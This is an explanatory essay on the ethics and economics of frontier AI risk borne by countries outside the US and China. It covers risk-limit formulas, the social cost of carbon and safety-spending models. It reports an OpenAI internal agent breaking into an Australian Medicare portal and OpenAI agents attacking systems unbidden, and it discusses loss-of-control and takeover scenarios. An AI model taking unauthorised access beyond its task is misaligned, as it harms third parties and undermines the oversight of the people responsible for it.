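# How a few countries' AI development exposes all countries to catastrophe, and what the others are owed

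## Who builds frontier AI and who bears the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These models write software, carry out research and, when a company sets them up as "agents", act on the internet without a person approving each step. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. A catastrophe from the technology could reach every country, so most of the people who would suffer it have no vote over the governments that could restrain these companies. International ethics and law have long addressed what a country owes to foreigners put at risk by activities on its soil, but people disagree sharply about the answer for AI.

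A *developer country* hosts companies at the frontier of AI. An *outside country* hosts none, whether it is rich like Norway or poor like Niger. A *middle power* is an outside country, or a bloc such as the European Union, whose market, industry or diplomatic weight is enough to influence the developer countries. The United States and China are the developer countries, and roughly four-fifths of the world's population lives outside them.

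### How concentrated development is

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports that the index's figure for China was $12.4 billion and that California alone received $218 billion. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that the Chinese figure understates the country's effort because it leaves out much state-directed funding. Even so, no other country comes close. European governments' AI contracts between 2013 and 2024 totaled about $3.7 billion, while five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) may make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it in AI infrastructure.

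Computing capacity is concentrated in the countries that spend the most on AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal put the American share of the world's "GPU cluster performance" at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%, which left about a tenth for everyone else. The measure covers the large groups of linked chips on which companies train and run their models. These figures are now a year and a half old, but spending since then gives little reason to think other countries' share has grown.

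Model counts look a little less lopsided. American companies produced 50 "notable" models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, up from 40 and 15 in 2024. South Korea's science ministry has a different count for 2025, with 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. But "notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and Brookings judges the Korean models to be below the best American and Chinese ones. The United States leads China narrowly in model performance, by less than three percentage points according to The Next Web. Talent is the most widely spread of the inputs to AI development. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, and Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head.

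The best-known exception, though only a partial one, is Mistral, a French company that still develops its own general-purpose models. Brookings says Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's financing and customers, and has moved towards hosting other firms' models and selling computing capacity in Europe. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 corporate and institutional investors, is building models for robots and factories and plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

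Saying that a "country" decides whether to develop AI is a simplification. In the United States, companies make that decision and the government allows them to. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of what private investors spent. In China, Segal argues, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. But the American government can intervene when it wants to. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic, a leading American developer, to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. The simplification is therefore fair enough for an argument about responsibility, because a developer country can stop or slow a frontier company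 and an outside country can't. Vashistha (2026) complained on these grounds in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed.

### Why borders give little protection

An *AI catastrophe* is harm from AI on a global scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would also count. People who worry about an AI catastrophe usually have in mind one of three ways it could happen.

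Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the possibility at the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, describing the risk that AI "moves so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening" (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). Software is easy to copy and runs on any suitable server, so a system that escaped supervision in one country could operate from another within minutes. A country that had banned frontier development would still have banks, hospitals and power stations on the same networks. If machines came to hold decisive economic and military power worldwide, no country would be beyond their reach. People disagree about whether such systems are close. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier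 companies expect past trends to continue, in which case "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

People could cause a catastrophe with AI that remains under their control, by using a capable model to design a pathogen or to attack the computer systems that keep a society running. The attacker might be a terrorist group, a government or the developer itself. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power. Closing borders gives some protection against disease. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept Covid-19 largely out for well over a year, but it is an island state with few neighbours, and that virus had not been engineered to spread. Distance gives no protection against a cyberattack. Export rules also stop working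 once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them.

War between great powers is the third route. If one side believes its rival is about to gain an unbeatable advantage from AI, it has a reason to strike first, and military systems that act faster than people can deliberate leave less time to correct a false alarm. A nuclear war would harm other countries even if no missile hit them. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues modelled the soot that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from famine. Australia fared relatively well in that model. Geography therefore gives a few countries some protection, but it gives almost none to a country that imports its grain.

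### How likely a catastrophe is

The published probabilities cover different events, and nobody has a track record of forecasting any of them. Many of the numbers still in circulation come from two older exercises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,800 published AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% for extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median rose to 10% when the question was reworded to name human inability to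 control AI as the cause. A good part of these numbers must reflect the wording, since the second question covers a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one.

Both exercises predate today's models and are best read as history. The more recent figures that get the most attention come from prominent individuals. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, put the chance that AI systems take over at 10 to 20%, and called it a wild guess. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean a good deal less than extinction. Neither number comes from a survey, and people who speak up about the danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Public opinion polls measure worry, and the one Forlini cites covers only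 the United States. In that *Politico* poll of September 2026, two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

The dispute between countries does not depend on settling the probability of human extinction. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance, well below the superforecasters' median, amounts to about eight million expected deaths among people now alive, roughly 6.5 million of them outside the United States and China.

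### The Medicare portal breach

AI developed in one country has already caused harm in another, in one small case. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health body, failed, and moved on to the portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the government found no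 sign that it had reached patient records. The government also knew of three other systems that the agent may have reached, two in health and one for crime statistics.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had not known. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

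Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York during the UN General Assembly, after telling Altman by telephone that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His deputy, Richard Marles, said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also conceded that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and not strongly protected. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee in Sydney (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

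The Australian government closed the portal, moved the data and commissioned a review of its readiness. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Companies would face significant penalties for breaching mandatory safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Legislation is due in 2027.

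This case is relevant because a company in California ran a test on terms it chose itself, the test had consequences in Canberra, and Australia found out because the company told it. The case is not evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Albanese himself called the direct effects minor, and the failure was partly due to a weakly defended website and an inbox that nobody was watching closely.

### The terms of the argument

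Economists would call the loss to Australia a *cross-border externality*, which is a gain or loss that one country's decision causes for people elsewhere and that the decision-maker does not count. The *national optimum* is the choice that is best for one country's own residents. To see what it leaves out, economists compare it with the choice of an imaginary *global planner*, who counts gains and losses in all countries. Making this comparison does not commit anybody to supporting world government.

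A *risk limit* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a country, or the planner, would still go ahead with development. In the simplest case, development brings a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. Going ahead is worth it on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so the risk limit is G/(G + L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world would gain 100 units from AI and lose 900 in a catastrophe. The highest probability of catastrophe the planner would accept is then 100/1,000, or 10%. A developer country that would receive 40% of the gain and suffer 5% of the loss weighs 40 units against 45, so its limit is 47%. An outside country with 0.5% of the gain and 1% of the loss has a limit of about 5%. If the true probability is 20%, the developer country goes ahead, while the planner and the outside country would both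 stop, even though all three have calculated correctly. The disagreement disappears if each country's share of the gain equals its share of the loss, so it matters a great deal how widely the gains actually spread.

To do such sums in money, analysts need a price for deaths. The *value of a statistical life* is the money value of preventing one death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value. Awkwardly, this method puts a higher price on deaths in rich countries than in poor ones, because richer people can pay more for safety.

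There are four main positions on what countries developing frontier AI should do. The first is that each state may decide for its own citizens, because it represents and answers to them. The second is that everyone's losses should count, because a death abroad is as bad as a death at home. The third is that exposed countries have a right to be heard before others put them at risk, whatever the balance of expected benefits and harms. The fourth is that the gains should be shared before anyone limits development, because the poorest countries may have the most to lose from delay.

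## The case for each country deciding for its own citizens

In the invented example above, the developer country goes ahead at any risk of catastrophe below 47%, while the global planner stops at 10%. Someone who thinks each state may decide for its own citizens can accept both numbers and still want the American government to use the higher one, because Americans elect that government, pay for it and obey its laws, and foreigners have governments of their own. People with this view usually add that a rival's lead would be worse for everyone, and that foreigners gain when the developer succeeds. Those are factual claims, and a global planner would act on them too if they were true. Only a government's special duty to its citizens gives it a reason to ignore foreigners' losses altogether.

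### A government's duty to its own people

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that everyone has a claim to protection, and that people are better protected when each has one particular state responsible for protecting them, just as patients do better when each has a named doctor. So even an impartial person can want governments to put their own citizens first. But this works only where each government can protect its people. Niger's government can't protect its people from a model that a company trains in California, and Goodin thought that when a state can't protect its people, they become everyone's responsibility again.

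The Trump administration has put the duty more bluntly. In January 2025 the president signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July, the White House said in *America's AI Action Plan* that winning the AI race would bring prosperity and security to the American people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. By September 2026 Trump had shortened the message to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as a sign of where American policy is heading.

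Later that month the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. But within a week of the summit Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

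Some of the companies accept the same kind of duty. Anthropic's witness, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first".

### Whether a rival's lead would be worse for everyone

Anthropic has also made the fullest version of the leadership argument. *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules that govern it, and it counts America's allies among the winners. Amodei, Anthropic's head, thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the whole world. In his view, Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems, which American companies are carefully preventing. If the Chinese projects kept control, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. On this argument, Japan or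 Australia should prefer an American lead even at some added risk of catastrophe, because the alternative is worse for them too.

The first of those reasons is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay it comes from. One of the main reasons Amodei (2026) gives for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay adds that milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies have not solved the problem, the argument depends on their being less careless than Chinese ones, which is harder to show. The military reason also has gaps. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination when drones also need minerals,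 factories and trained crews. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the assumption that new capabilities spread almost immediately into armies and economies, and notes that people have been saying the decisive moment is two years away since at least 2017. The strongest part of the argument may be that many people in outside countries would rather live under American influence than Chinese, though that preference varies between countries and nobody can assume it for all of them.

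### What Amodei would accept as a slowdown

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

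As Bauschard reports the essay, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, Amodei had said, as a rough estimate, that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. But the American lead in models is now small and probably doesn't allow the year or two he hopes for. He wants to widen it by keeping advanced chips from China. At Davos in 2026 he compared selling them there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026), and put the American lead in chipmaking at several years.

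Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes laws, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". In December Amodei went slightly further, saying that a temporary halt might be worth considering if the other major powers joined, though he doubted that it would last (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)).

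He has critics on both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, favours a deal but thinks Beijing will never sign one that leaves it permanently second. A slowdown capped by the American lead would offer roughly that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, question the cap, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American ones slowed down.

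### Gains for foreigners, and Beijing's position

Of the three arguments, the claim that outsiders gain from the developer's success needs the least defence in principle. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a cure found in Boston also works in Lagos. The *Action Plan* calls for the American government to export the whole range of American AI, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join its alliance. This access is conditional, and Washington's export-control order to Anthropic in June showed that the developer's government can cut it off. Outsiders can therefore hope to share the gains but are not entitled to them. How much of the gain crosses borders is a separate empirical question.

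Beijing uses this argument much more than the one from national advantage, at least when it addresses foreigners. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the foreign ministry issued in October 2023, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive blocs and attempts to cut other countries off from the supply of AI technology. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it published a similar action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In his speech to the 2026 conference, Xi still complained of "overstretching the national security concept", a line that The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* highlights.

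Chinese documents for domestic use read differently. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan treats AI as a field of international competition and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. An equal right to develop AI also doesn't include a right to stop anyone else from developing it. The Chinese and US governments are therefore closer on who decides than their speeches suggest, because each keeps the choice for itself. Rendall and colleagues do see a difference in conduct, and judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

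### The precedent of the social cost of carbon

American officials have already had to decide whether to count foreigners' losses when calculating the *social cost of carbon*, the dollar value of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies used this figure to judge whether a rule on cars or power stations was worth its cost. Most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States falls abroad, so the figure depends heavily on whose losses are included.

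| Administration | Whose damage counts | Damage from a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, by 2016 | Everyone's | about $50 |
| Trump, first term | US residents' | about $1 to $7 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Everyone's | $51 |
| Biden, from 2023 | Everyone's | $190 |
| Trump, second term | Agencies are to avoid the estimate | none |

The fall from about $50 to $7 comes entirely from changing which countries' damage is counted, since both figures discount future damage at 3% a year. The $1 figure uses a 7% rate. The later rise to $190 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopting newer climate research and a discount rate of about 2%, not from how it counted damage to foreigners.

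Obama's officials gave two reasons for using a global figure. A ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and the United States could not solve the problem alone even by cutting its own emissions to zero. Trump withdrew their estimates in March 2017 and sent agencies back to a 2003 budget-office circular. Under that circular, agencies were to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately. The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi had defended that approach in 2016, arguing that Americans pay for the rules and Congress passes the laws on their behalf. But a federal appeals court upheld the use of a global figure in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge in California threw out the repeal of a methane rule partly because the government had counted only domestic damage.

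Biden's EPA added that counting only the damage inside the United States leaves out some of the harm to Americans, because damage abroad also affects them through trade, migration and conflict. Even the domestic damage isn't necessarily small. Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated in *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018) that a ton of carbon dioxide did $48 of damage to the United States, out of $417 worldwide.

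Supporters of the global figure also appeal to reciprocity. If each country counts only its own damage, every country cuts too little, and Americans suffer from everyone else's emissions. Other countries may count damage abroad if the United States does. Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz made this case in *Think Global* (2017), noting that Canada had adopted the American global estimates. Because the argument appeals to American self-interest, foreign cuts have to make up for what Americans lose on their own. Avoiding a ton of emissions at a cost of $50 spares Americans about $7 in damage. To recover the other $43, they need foreigners to cut about six extra tons, but the rest of the world emits only about seven tons for each American ton. Cheaper cuts need less in return, but at $50, the top of the range, nearly everybody would have to reciprocate.

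The second Trump administration has abandoned the argument without settling it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump abolished the group of officials that had produced the estimates, and in May the White House told agencies they should rarely need to put a dollar value on greenhouse-gas damage. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. So American policy in 2026 no longer follows the domestic view of 2017, because it mostly leaves out Americans' losses too.

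The reciprocity argument partly carries over to AI. Only two countries matter instead of nearly two hundred, so American restraint could benefit Americans overall if China alone reciprocated. But the argument gives Washington no selfish reason to care about people whose governments can do nothing in return. Niger, for example, has no frontier AI companies to restrain. The stakes of leaving people out are also larger with AI. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so counting only American deaths in a human extinction would miss 24 out of every 25. That count would still include every American, so even a government that counts nobody else has a strong reason to be careful.

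### Favouring citizens and endangering foreigners

A father may pay for his own daughter's schooling without paying for a stranger's child, but he may not dump poison in the stranger's well to save money for the fees. Most defenders of partiality accept such a limit. David Miller, a well-known philosophical defender of national loyalty, holds in *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005) that our duty not to violate basic rights is equally strong towards fellow citizens and foreigners. Thomas Pogge similarly argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that nationality may weaken our duty to help distant people, but not our duty to avoid harming them. Goodin noticed that states often owe foreigners more restraint than they owe their own people. For example, a government may tax and conscript its own citizens for the common good, but not another country's.

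Spending the gains from AI on Americans first is like paying the school fees. Exposing Norwegians to a risk of death so that Americans can have those gains looks more like the well, since the danger starts with something American companies do and the American government allows. The best objection is that every country puts foreigners at some risk, and banning all such risks would forbid ordinary life. Airliners occasionally crash on foreign towns, for example, and few people think this makes flying unjust. So it isn't enough to distinguish harming foreigners from helping them less. We also need a view of how large a risk is tolerable, and on what terms. But a risk of a few per cent of killing everyone is far greater than the risk from an airliner, and the foreigners exposed to the aviation risk have their own airlines and agreed safety rules.

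The more serious reply is that if China is going to build dangerous AI anyway, the United States may defend its own people even if this does some harm to others. The right to self-defence justifies a good deal of harm, but mainly to the attacker. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that you may kill a person who is about to kill you, even a blameless one, but may not save yourself by running over a bystander. Outside countries are bystanders here. The laws of war are more permissive and allow an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided that their deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage.

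Even on the permissive rule, a government has to show that there is a threat and that it has no safer way to meet it. Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat in its usual form, and Washington and Beijing have barely begun a dialogue on superintelligence, which is a safer way to meet it. A government can also help create the threat it cites. Bauschard warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out, and act while it still could. Above all, nobody can tell whether civilian deaths are excessive without counting them. A government that claims self-defence therefore has to count the citizens of other countries, such as Norwegians and Nigeriens, and show that fewer of them would die if it raced than if it held back, or that what it is defending is worth the additional deaths.

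## The case for counting everyone's losses

Someone who thinks a death in Lagos is as bad as a death in Los Angeles will want a developer country to count both before it lets its companies run a risk. This kind of impartiality is often considered demanding. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer used it to argue that people in rich countries should give away much of what they earn, which few of them do. Counting foreigners' losses from AI is much less demanding, because the only gains a government may have to forgo are those it would get by putting other people in danger.

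### When national and global limits differ

The earlier formula for the risk limit becomes simpler if L, the world's loss, covers the whole drop from the good outcome to the catastrophe, including the gains the world would have missed. In the earlier example, L is then 1,000 instead of 900. The planner goes ahead as long as G is greater than p × L, so the risk limit is G/L, which is still 10%.

A country that counts only its own residents does the same sum with its own shares. If it receives a fraction g of the gain and bears a fraction s of the loss, it compares g × G with p × s × L, and its limit is

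(g/s) × (G/L).

A country that bears 10% of the loss has a limit six times the planner's if it gets 60% of the gain, and a fifth of the planner's if it gets 2%. If its shares of the gain and the loss are equal, they cancel out and its limit is the same as the planner's.

So this gap requires both selfishness and gains that are more concentrated than the losses. A country's size doesn't matter either, since a tiny state with a thousandth of both the gains and the losses has the same limit as the planner. And because each set of shares adds up to 100%, if one country's limit is above the planner's, at least one other country's must be below it.

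Nobody knows each country's share of the gain or the loss. The loss share is hard even to define, because it depends on how one values deaths in rich and poor countries. The gain could be spread very unevenly if AI mostly produces profits for its owners, and much more evenly if it mostly produces cheap medicines. Still, under the formula, an American official who says the United States would make the same choice on everyone's behalf has to believe that the American share of the gain is no larger than the American share of the loss.

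### Safety as a global public good

Sharing the gains evenly would not fix the other half of the problem, which is who pays for safety. As Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A low risk of catastrophe fits that description well. If American research makes an AI takeover less likely, people in Niger are safer too, and the United States could not exclude them if it tried. (It could keep the research itself secret, so the lower risk is the public good, and the technique that produced it need not be.)

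If a safety measure costs $10 billion and reduces the world's expected losses by $50 billion, the planner buys it. A country that would bear 10% of those losses counts only $5 billion of the benefit, so it won't pay the $10 billion by itself. Its share of the gains from AI doesn't affect this calculation. The table compares the two gaps when the planner's risk limit is 10%.

| Share of the gain | Share of the loss | Country's risk limit | Part of safety's benefit that the country counts |
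|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

An agreement to split the cost would close the spending gap. If every country paid in proportion to its share of the loss, this one would pay $1 billion for a benefit of $5 billion and would gladly agree. Without an agreement, each country has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies have the same reason, since they bear the costs of safety and capture little of the benefit.

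Some states may be an exception. They may be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", with so much at stake and so many resources that they provide a public good whether or not anyone else contributes. In the example, a country that bears 10% of the loss would still pay for any measure whose total benefit was more than ten times its cost. The United States might be in that position if safety research is cheap and effective enough, though competition between developers could undo some of the benefit.

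### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), models how much a self-interested country should pay to reduce that risk. Jones first compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He then uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies set at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per head, or something like 5–10% of income a year if spread over 10 or 20 years. But that is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and it's not obvious that money can remove it.

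The model therefore adds the effectiveness of spending. One person, whom economists call a *representative agent*, stands for everybody. This person divides an income between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years extinction either happens or doesn't, with a probability δ(x) that falls as safety spending rises. The best division is the one where moving a further dollar from consumption to safety makes the agent neither better nor worse off:

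u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

On the left is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the rest of the agent's life, V, which β discounts because it lies in the future. This is the model's first-order condition. Jones rearranges it into a form that is easier to use:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

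Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. He assumes a 1% risk and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, so he concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on safety.

Jones's full calculation gives a much higher figure. Its baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This amount is higher than 1.8% mainly because the baseline assumes spending is much more effective than the cautious value of 0.01 implies. Nobody has measured how effective it is. When Jones drew his main assumptions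 at random ten million times, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the draws.

The annual figures look too high on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version, Jones seems to count ten years of spending towards the fall in risk but only one year towards the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, Americans should spend nothing in the baseline, because even the first dollar brings them only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simpler estimate also shrinks, from 1.8% of GDP a year to about 0.18%, but stays above zero because Jones assumes how effective the spending is instead of deriving it. That is still around $50 billion a year, some 15 times what the federal government spent on all non-defence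 AI research in 2025.

This correction makes it more important to count foreigners' losses. If the world's losses are ten times America's, the same first dollar buys about $4 worth of safety for people everywhere, and a planner who counts everyone's losses would spend heavily where a self-interested American government would spend nothing. If the risk is higher, at 5%, the first dollar is worth about $2 to Americans alone, so they should pay for at least some safety whether or not they care about anyone else.

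A model with a single representative agent can't show any of this. The agent pays for all the safety and gets all the benefit, so nobody can free-ride and nobody is left out. The agent has an American income and value of life. If it represents the United States, the model omits the lives that American spending saves abroad. If it represents the world, the model assumes that everyone has that income and value of life, and that one government can tax them all. Jones acknowledges a gap at the end, where he remarks that AI companies impose "huge externalities" on others and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

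### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones's 2025 model takes the development of AI for granted. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he had asked whether to develop it at all if it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. This result also matters for the gap between countries, since gains in lifespan could spread much more widely than profits.

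In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what a benevolent planner for all of humanity would choose if AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect growth of 1.75% a year if people keep control, because slow human decisions would limit it. If people hand control to AI, growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They assume that people could not take control back, so the faster growth comes with a risk of extinction, either immediately or later.

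The answer turns on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which a number called θ measures. If θ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get through consumption alone. Take θ = 2, where the value of consuming C times the bare minimum is 1 − 1/C. People who consume ten times the minimum already have 0.9 out of a possible 1. Even unlimited wealth could add only 0.1, so it can't justify more than a 10% chance of losing everything. If θ is exactly 1, value rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. The same people would then accept up to a two-thirds chance of extinction in return for a hundredfold increase in their consumption. (The incomes are invented, and the example leaves out growth over time.)

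Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, in line with most studies of how people treat risk. On that assumption, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up such AI altogether if the risk could not be reduced to zero. With θ at 1 or below, the gains can outweigh the danger, though the planner would still pay a lot for safety. They admit that using a formula for individual risk-taking to judge the survival of humanity is largely untested. This is a big assumption, and the difference between 10% and two-thirds shows how much the results depend on it.

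Their planner also considers only humanity's total consumption, so a trillion dollars counts the same whether it all goes to California or is spread across the world. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, so if most of the gains went to the rich, a planner who considered distribution would accept less risk than this one does.

Growiec and Prettner point out that, in practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest they are unusually comfortable with risk. They may therefore differ from the planner in their attitude to risk as well as in their share of the gains.

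### Neglecting foreigners or neglecting the future

If governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe, they may be neglecting foreigners or people not yet born. In 2020, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, debated which matters more. They were discussing Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), which argued that people spend more on safety as they get richer, so faster growth might get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner.

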